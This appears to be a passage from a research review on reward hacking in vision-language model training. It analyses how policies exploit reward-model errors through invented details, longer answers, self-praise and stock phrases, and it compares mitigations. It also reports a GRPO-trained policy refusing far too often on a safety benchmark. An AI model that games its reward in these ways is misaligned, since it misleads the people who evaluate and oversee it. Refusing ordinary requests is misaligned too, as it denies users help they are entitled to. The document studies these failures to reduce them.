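A reward error matters only if training moves the policy towards the answers it affects. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO and PPO. In the simplest case, with one prompt and no similarity between answers, each answer's logit $z(y)$ (the number that the model converts into a probability) changes at the rate

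$$\frac{d z(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. An answer gains most if it scores above average and is already likely.

Suppose the policy describes the kitchen photo accurately and in detail 5% of the time, for a reward of 1. In 60% of cases it adds a newspaper that isn't there, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 0.8. In the other 35% it gives another bad description, for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.53. The accurate description's logit rises at a rate of 0.024 and the newspaper description's at 0.162, about seven times as fast. Because the newspaper description's logit rises so much faster, the accurate description becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest reward.

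A reward model's error can do harm without giving a bad answer the highest score. Shang and colleagues prove that a moderately overrated answer can hold back a policy for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Other errors do little damage, such as scoring a bad answer wrongly but still below average. Some errors even help. If a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one, underrating it can help the policy avoid settling on it.

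Errors on very rare answers are also harmless in this analysis, but only for a limited time. For the guarantee to hold through longer training, the answers must be exponentially rarer. The proofs assume a simplified policy and exact gradients. In experiments on real text models, the researchers adjusted reward-model accuracy to ignore errors that were probably harmless. The adjusted figure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

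When training uses many prompts, the likelihood of exploitation also depends on how many of them reward the same error. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model that learned 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, a rule accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers kept this error rate constant and varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

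Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each of the 64 problems had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 shared the same one, the average after training was 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. This happened because all the problems update the same parameters. If the wrong answer 37 is accepted on only one problem, training on the other 63 makes it less likely, but if it is accepted on all of them, every problem reinforces it.

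The ten runs with the shared answer ranged from 2% to 56%, so the rise in their average above 13% could be chance at this learning rate. At a higher learning rate, all ten runs showed an increase, by 60 percentage points on average. Sharing the wrong answer led to more exploitation at every learning rate where training was stable.

A toy model suggests why a stock refusal that earns reward on every question is so damaging, and it fits the view that blind spots are more dangerous than scattered errors. It can't show how large the effect would be in a VLM.

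### Is some exploitation inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that it is. They borrow a model from economics in which an agent divides a limited effort among several qualities, and the evaluation measures only some of them. Let $w_i$ be the true importance of quality $i$, $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$ the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if the quality's weight were

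$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures it}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if not.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose completeness and accuracy matter equally in a photo description, but the evaluation measures only completeness. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and both measured and true weights equal to 1, the agent acts as if completeness were worth 1 and accuracy 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into completeness and 20% into accuracy. Total quality is then about 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best.

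The proof compares the agent with an ideal one that has the same resources, not with the agent before training. A policy could neglect accuracy by this standard and still become more accurate than it was, so the result doesn't imply that training makes answers worse. Wang and Huang list experimental tests as future work.

Their argument about single scores is less convincing. They argue that a reward model with one output measures only one quality, however large the model is, so nearly everything else goes unchecked. But the true objective in their own model is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities, and a score that matched that sum would cause no distortion. Distortion therefore depends on which qualities the score responds to, and in what proportions, not on how many numbers the reward model outputs.

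Mahmoud and colleagues give an example of unmeasured qualities getting worse. Even with the strong verifier, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The answers had become more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Quality fell below its starting level, which is worse than the theory requires.

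## Which measures reduce exploitation, and what do they cost?

Developers can make the reward harder to exploit, or they can limit how much they optimize the policy against it. Most experiments with VLMs have taken the first approach. The reported result is usually a higher benchmark score, which is only indirect evidence of less exploitation, because a policy can improve for other reasons.

### Giving the reward model more facts

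A written description of a photo might help a reward model catch invented details it would otherwise miss, such as a newspaper that isn't in the photo. Sun and colleagues tried this in 2023 with LLaVA-RLHF, after finding that their first reward model sometimes overlooked hallucinations. They added five captions to the reward model's input for each photo from the COCO dataset, and three written explanations of the correct answer for each question from A-OKVQA, a visual question dataset. The reward model received these texts both when it learned from preference pairs and when it scored the policy's answers.

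They also adjusted the score with two rules. One deducted points for a wrong choice on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, which made up about 22,000 of the 72,000 training prompts. The other deducted points for length, because longer answers tended to contain more hallucinations. They called the whole method Factually Augmented RLHF.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO. A GPT-4 model scores the answers on the first two benchmarks. POPE has questions about whether particular objects are in a photo, and MMBench has multiple-choice questions.

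| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| RLHF, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 50.8 |
| RLHF, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| Factually Augmented RLHF, 13B reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

Ordinary RLHF with the larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 7 points but left the MMHal hallucination rating unchanged. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy exploiting the reward model with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The added facts and rules raised the MMHal rating by 0.3, a total of about 29 points over 96 questions. The POPE score fell slightly, so there is no sign that the policy got better at recognising which objects are present.

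The experiment added the captions, the answer check and the length penalty together, so it can't show which of them helped. The length penalty alone might explain some of the gain, since the paper warns that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal. The 60% improvement on MMHal in the paper's abstract is relative to other models, and better supervised data had already raised the rating from 1.3 to 1.8 before reinforcement learning began.

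Captions never mention everything in a photo. If all five captions leave out a newspaper that is on the table, the reward model may penalise a response for mentioning it. Later developers have tended to supply a reference answer instead, as ByteDance did for Seed1.5-VL. A strong model can write one for almost any image, but its mistakes then become part of the reward.

### Replacing one score with explicit criteria

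When a description gets a single overall score, vivid writing can make up for mentioning a newspaper that isn't in the image. A rubric scores each criterion separately, so developers can decide which errors no other strength can offset.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward system called RLR³. Several large models write a rubric for each training question and mark each criterion as essential or additional. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. For criteria that a program can't check, a language model compares the answer with a reference text and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The total reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

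The system withholds the correct values from the model that extracts values, so that model can't copy them. It also withholds the image from the scorer, which might otherwise work out the answer from the image and credit a response that never gave it. This makes sense for questions with short answers. But if the response describes a kitchen, a scorer without the photo can catch a newspaper that the response made up only if the rubric or the reference text gives it enough information.

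Yu and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter VLM. They trained it on three question sets, using either the rubric reward or an ordinary verifiable reward. The average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 before training to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the verifiable reward, and to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with the rubric reward.

The rubrics therefore added between 0.8 and 1.7 points. The researchers picked the best of ten checkpoints from each run using the same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates both sets of scores. Most of these benchmarks have known answers, so they don't measure the quality of long descriptions. On many of them, scores levelled off or declined sooner in runs with the verifiable reward than in the rubric runs. Exploitation of the narrower reward could cause this, but so could ordinary overfitting, which is how the paper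 describes it.

A test of the scorer itself gives more direct evidence. The researchers constructed 1,000 bad responses, 250 in each of four categories, and measured how often the scorer gave them undeserved credit. The adversarial responses came from deliberate attempts to find the scorer's weaknesses. The table gives the rates as percentages.

| Scorer | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
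|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| With access to the image | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| With access to the correct values | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| Without the checking program | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

All four versions scored ordinary responses with 94.6% to 95.3% accuracy, so a standard accuracy test would have missed these differences. The differences are modest, and hiding the image barely changed the results on adversarial responses. Even the full design gave undeserved credit to 18% of adversarial responses, and a training run gives the policy many thousands of chances to find similar ones.

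An adversarial audit is useful before any training run because it takes little compute. Developers could add self-praise, or a mention of a newspaper that isn't in the image, to good answers and check whether the reward model scores them higher. The audit will only find weaknesses that a person or an attacking model tests for.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies rubrics to models that generate and edit images. For each labelled pair of images, a VLM writes five explanations of the human preference. The method discards any that don't lead to the same preference in a second check, and another model merges the rest into one rubric. A VLM judge then uses the rubric to compare two new images, and the winner gets a fixed reward and the loser a fixed penalty.

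The rubric raised the judges' agreement with human labels by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. With Qwen3-VL-8B as judge, agreement on edited images rose from 59.2% to 65.5%. After training, the score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, rose from 0.66 to 0.80. These results concern image generators, so they are weak evidence about VLMs that write answers.

The paper argues that a frozen judge with explicit criteria makes reward hacking less likely. The stronger argument for this is that people can read and correct the criteria. Freezing the judge is a weaker one, because developers normally freeze ordinary reward models during policy training too, and a fixed judge gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. A drawback of the fixed rewards is that a trivial difference between two images produces as large an update as an obvious one.

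A policy can also exploit the rubric's criteria. In the text experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with even an accurate verifier led to answers that met more of the rubric but were less accurate and less concise. For the kitchen photo, a policy could satisfy "mentions the mug" by listing every object usually found in a kitchen. An essential criterion against invented objects would help if the scorer can recognise them.

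### Checking perception first

A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether the policy read a chart correctly or guessed. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) classified a VLM's errors on WeMath, a visual mathematics benchmark, before and after GRPO. Reasoning errors fell substantially, but errors in reading the image hardly changed.

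Their method, PEARL, trains and tests perception separately. GPT-4.1 first writes a checklist of short questions about each training image, such as how many bars a chart has. The policy answers the checklist five times, and a rule computes the average share of correct answers, $\bar R_p$. If the share is zero, the program skips the main problem. Otherwise the policy attempts the problem five times, and the program scales the advantages of those attempts:

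$$A \leftarrow A \cdot \min(\bar R_p,\ 0.5)$$

If the policy gets 20% of the checklist right, the program multiplies the advantages by 0.2. If it gets half or more right, the multiplier is 0.5. The policy also earns a reward for its checklist answers, with a weight of 0.1 in the training objective.

The gate is easy to pass. With four questions and five attempts, one correct answer out of 20 is enough, although the multiplier is then only 0.05. The same multiplier applies to every attempt at a problem. If the policy reaches the right answer twice, once by reading the chart correctly and once by making up the figures, both attempts get the same reward. PEARL therefore shifts training towards problems whose images the policy can read, but it doesn't detect fabricated evidence in an individual answer.

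Even so, the policies improved more than with standard algorithms. The table gives the average accuracy on six visual reasoning benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. All the rewards were verifiable.

| Policy | Before | GRPO | DAPO | Vision-SR1 | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 31.8 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 | 39.8 |
| 7B | 40.1 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 42.1 | 47.9 |

DAPO is a fairer baseline for PEARL than GRPO, because PEARL and DAPO both skip at least some prompts that give no useful signal. PEARL led DAPO by about 3 points at both model sizes. (The abstract reports a 6.6-point lead over GRPO on the MathVerse benchmark, but the paper's results show 5.6 points for the smaller model and 4.4 for the larger.) Perception errors on WeMath also fell.

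Some of this improvement may come from the extra questions that GPT-4.1 provides. The paper reports that training on the checklist reward alone also improved reasoning, which supports that explanation. The method needs a checklist for every problem and twice as many rollouts, although the checklist answers are short.

Vision-SR1, introduced in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), uses no outside model. The policy describes the image, then tries to answer the question using only that description. If it succeeds, it earns a reward for visual understanding. For example, if its description of a bar chart omitted the March bar, the policy would fail a question about March sales.

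However, an invented description also passes if it leads to the right answer, and any description passes if general knowledge is enough to answer the question. The paper cautions that higher accuracy may sometimes reflect better use of language shortcuts instead of better perception. In the comparison by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, Vision-SR1 did better than GRPO with the smaller policy but worse with the larger one.

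Both methods rely on questions with known answers. To use a checklist for open-ended descriptions, developers would have to check each description's claims against the image. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a keyword list is too crude for that check.

### Strengthening or varying the reward model

A larger reward model may judge answers better without reducing hallucinations. In the LLaVA-RLHF experiments, replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with the 13-billion one raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 5.6 points, but the MMHal rating stayed at 1.8 and MMBench accuracy fell by 1.9 points. The larger model also had a higher-resolution image encoder, so these changes may not be due to size alone.

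Averaging several reward models can cancel errors that the models don't share. In the BaseReward project, Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that averaging raised accuracy on reward benchmarks to 82.6%, from 81.0% for the best single model. They didn't test whether averaging made exploitation less likely. For text models, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which ensembles reduced reward hacking.

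Suppose three reward models each give the plain kitchen description a score of 1. Two of them give the newspaper description 2, and the third gives it −1. Averaging the scores gives a tie, while taking the lowest score favours the plain description. But if all three models were trained on labels from the same GPT-4 model, they might all give the newspaper description 2, and no way of combining them would help. Taking the lowest score also lowers the reward for good answers that one model underrates. Each extra reward model has to score every rollout, though scoring several answers in one pass would reduce the added computation.

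Another option is to retrain the reward model on human labels of the policy's new answers. If the policy starts adding wine glasses to every table it describes, annotators can mark those answers down, and the next reward model can learn from the labels. Sun and colleagues called this approach costly and doubted that more preference data would necessarily make the reward model better at visual judgments. At the price they paid, five rounds of 10,000 comparisons would cost $15,000, though pausing the training run for each round may be a bigger obstacle.

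AI labels would be faster, but Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots. The policy experiments by Sun, Yang, Zhou and their colleagues all used fixed reward models, so they can't show how much retraining them would help.

Miao and colleagues instead try to stop the reward model from learning irrelevant features. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and answer into a small internal representation $Z$ before scoring it. If $X$ is the input and $Y$ the preference label, training in essence maximises

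$$I(Z; Y) - \gamma\, I(Z; X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the compression. The representation should keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. With GPT-4 as judge, text policies trained against InfoRM won more comparisons than those trained against a standard reward model.

This can remove accidental patterns, but not a bias in the labels. If annotators often prefer vivid descriptions with invented details, vividness predicts the label, so training still encourages the model to rely on it.

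A strong bottleneck might also discard visual information that a VLM's reward model needs to catch hallucinations, if the image adds little to predicting the labels. Li and colleagues' reward models were almost as accurate on familiar data without the images. The InfoRM experiments used only text, so this risk remains a conjecture.

### Limiting the optimisation

A KL penalty slows real improvement as well as exploitation. Yang and colleagues' most conservative run, which used a high KL coefficient and a low learning rate, did not increase hallucination but also did not improve performance on WildVision.

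The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to text models gives an idea of what early stopping costs. Let $x$ be the policy's distance from its starting point as a multiple of the distance at which quality peaks. Substituting this into their formula gives

$$\frac{R(x)}{R_{\text{peak}}} = x\,(1 - \log x)$$

The distance is the square root of the KL divergence, so stopping training at a quarter of the best divergence gives $x = 0.5$ and keeps about 85% of the possible gain. Continuing to four times the best divergence gives $x = 2$ and keeps only 61%. Stopping too early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor. It is unknown whether VLMs follow the same curve.

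Developers still need a way to tell when to stop training. A human-rated sample or a benchmark with known answers can help, but it should be separate from the final test. Otherwise, developers choose the policy and evaluate it on the same questions, as happened with the checkpoints in the RLR³ experiments.

Miao and colleagues propose an automatic warning for text models. They record where answers from before reinforcement learning fall in InfoRM's internal representation, then measure how far each new answer lies from them. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the original answers vary in each direction. A new answer counts as an outlier if a distance that large would be very unlikely among the original answers, for example with a probability below 1%. A rising share of outliers suggests that training should stop.

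They also use the distance as a training penalty in place of the KL penalty. A KL penalty applies to any change in wording, even a harmless one, while this penalty applies only if the answer's internal representation becomes unusual. In their experiments with four text models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 had classified as reward hacking were consistently outliers.

For VLMs, long passages of self-praise would probably stand out too. An invented newspaper might not, because the original policy's descriptions already include invented objects. An unusually good answer could also count as an outlier.

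Gradient regularisation, another way to restrain training, penalises large gradients. This favours policies whose expected reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. It might discourage fragile exploits, but a stock phrase that earns reward on every prompt could be very stable. The penalty also adds computation to each training step.

The mildest way to use a reward model is to filter supervised data. Sun and colleagues used theirs to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of the original LLaVA training data, then fine-tuned LLaVA on the rest. This prevents the policy from searching for answers that exploit the reward model's errors, but it also yields very little improvement. LLaVA-Bench scores were between 81.2 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 for the original model, and the MMHal rating hardly changed.

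### Moving beyond reward scores

If scores are the problem, a policy might instead learn why people prefer one answer to another. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes PrefMind, which trains two copies of the same VLM, a Generator that serves as the policy and a Critic.

Each round begins with a photo, a request and two answers, one of which humans are known to prefer. The Critic judges the pair and writes a critique. The Generator reads the critique but not the verdict, makes its own judgment and writes a correction. The Critic then judges again. Correct judgments earn rewards, and both models can earn a bonus if the Critic's first judgment was wrong and the discussion corrects it.

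If the Generator's judgment and the Critic's revised judgment are both correct, the Generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer. The Critic compares the new answer with the old one without being told which is new, and its choice determines the Generator's reward.

PrefMind still uses rewards, but they come from the verdicts of a Critic that keeps learning rather than the scores of a fixed reward model. However, the Critic learns only from the human-labelled pairs, not from its comparisons of the Generator's new answers, so no human label corrects it if it misses an invented newspaper in one of those answers.

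Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL policies with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 39,369 pairs, roughly a quarter of them about safety. GPT-4.1 graded the answers on benchmarks that needed a model as judge. The table gives the average of eight scores for safety, open-ended answers and general visual ability. The direct variant of PrefMind writes its answer from scratch instead of improving the preferred one.

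| Policy | Before | PrefMind | PrefMind, direct variant | GRPO | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 56.9 | 59.3 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| 4B | 70.9 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| 8B | 72.9 | 76.4 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 73.4 |

PrefMind had the best average at the two larger sizes, but GRPO and DPO did better at 2B. At 8B, the direct variant only matched PPO, so much of PrefMind's lead there seems to depend on starting from a good human-preferred answer. The paper lists one random seed, so differences of a point or two could change with another.

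The safety results are more relevant to exploitation. SIUO, a benchmark of requests that become risky only in combination with an image, scores safety and effectiveness separately. In the 4B model, GRPO raised the safety score from 43.7 to 70.7 but cut effectiveness from 92.2 to 24.0, probably because the policy refused far too often. PrefMind raised safety less, to 50.3, but effectiveness fell only to 89.2.

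Scalar rewards alone don't explain this, because PPO kept effectiveness at 88.0 at the same size, and at 2B, DPO cut it from 49.7 to 26.3 without a reward model. The safety pairs always favour the safe answer, so the preference data may have encouraged refusal regardless of the method. PrefMind resisted this at all three sizes, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the method was responsible.

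PrefMind also prompts the Generator to keep the new answer about as long as the old one, or shorter. This precaution against gains from length alone adds little work. The rest of the method is resource-intensive, since it trains two full models, generates several judgments for each pair and needs human labels throughout.

The table summarises the evidence and the main cost of each measure.

| Measure | Evidence in VLM training | Main cost |
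|---|---|---|
| Captions, known answers and a length penalty | LLaVA-RLHF raised MMHal from 1.8 to 2.1, with no separate test of each part | Captions or answers for the training images |
| Rubrics for each question | RLR³ gained 0.8 to 1.7 points over a verifiable reward | Strong models to write the rubrics, plus a trained scorer |
| One rubric learned from preferences | None from Auto-Rubric, which trained image generators and editors | Labelled pairs and a VLM judge |
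| Adversarial audit | RLR³'s audit tested the scorer, not a policy | Constructing bad answers |
| Perception checklist | PEARL scored about 3 points above DAPO on visual reasoning | A checklist for each problem and twice as many rollouts |
| Answering from a description | Vision-SR1 beat GRPO at 3B but not at 7B | An extra answer for each description |
| Larger reward model | LLaVA-RLHF scored higher on LLaVA-Bench, with no change on MMHal | More memory and compute |
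| Averaging reward models | BaseReward's developers tested it only on reward benchmarks | An extra scoring run for each added model |
| Retraining on new answers | LLaVA-RLHF's developers considered it but chose another method | New labels and pauses in training |
| Information bottleneck | InfoRM's experiments used only text models | Possible loss of visual information |
| High KL penalty with a low learning rate | One Molmo2-4B run avoided extra hallucination but barely improved | Most of the possible gain |
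| Early stopping | Generative RLHF-V policies showed no self-praise after two epochs, unlike one trained for five with a different reward model | A separate, trusted test and some lost improvement |
| Joint training with a Critic | PrefMind had the best average at 4B and 8B, but not at 2B | Two trained models and human-labelled pairs |
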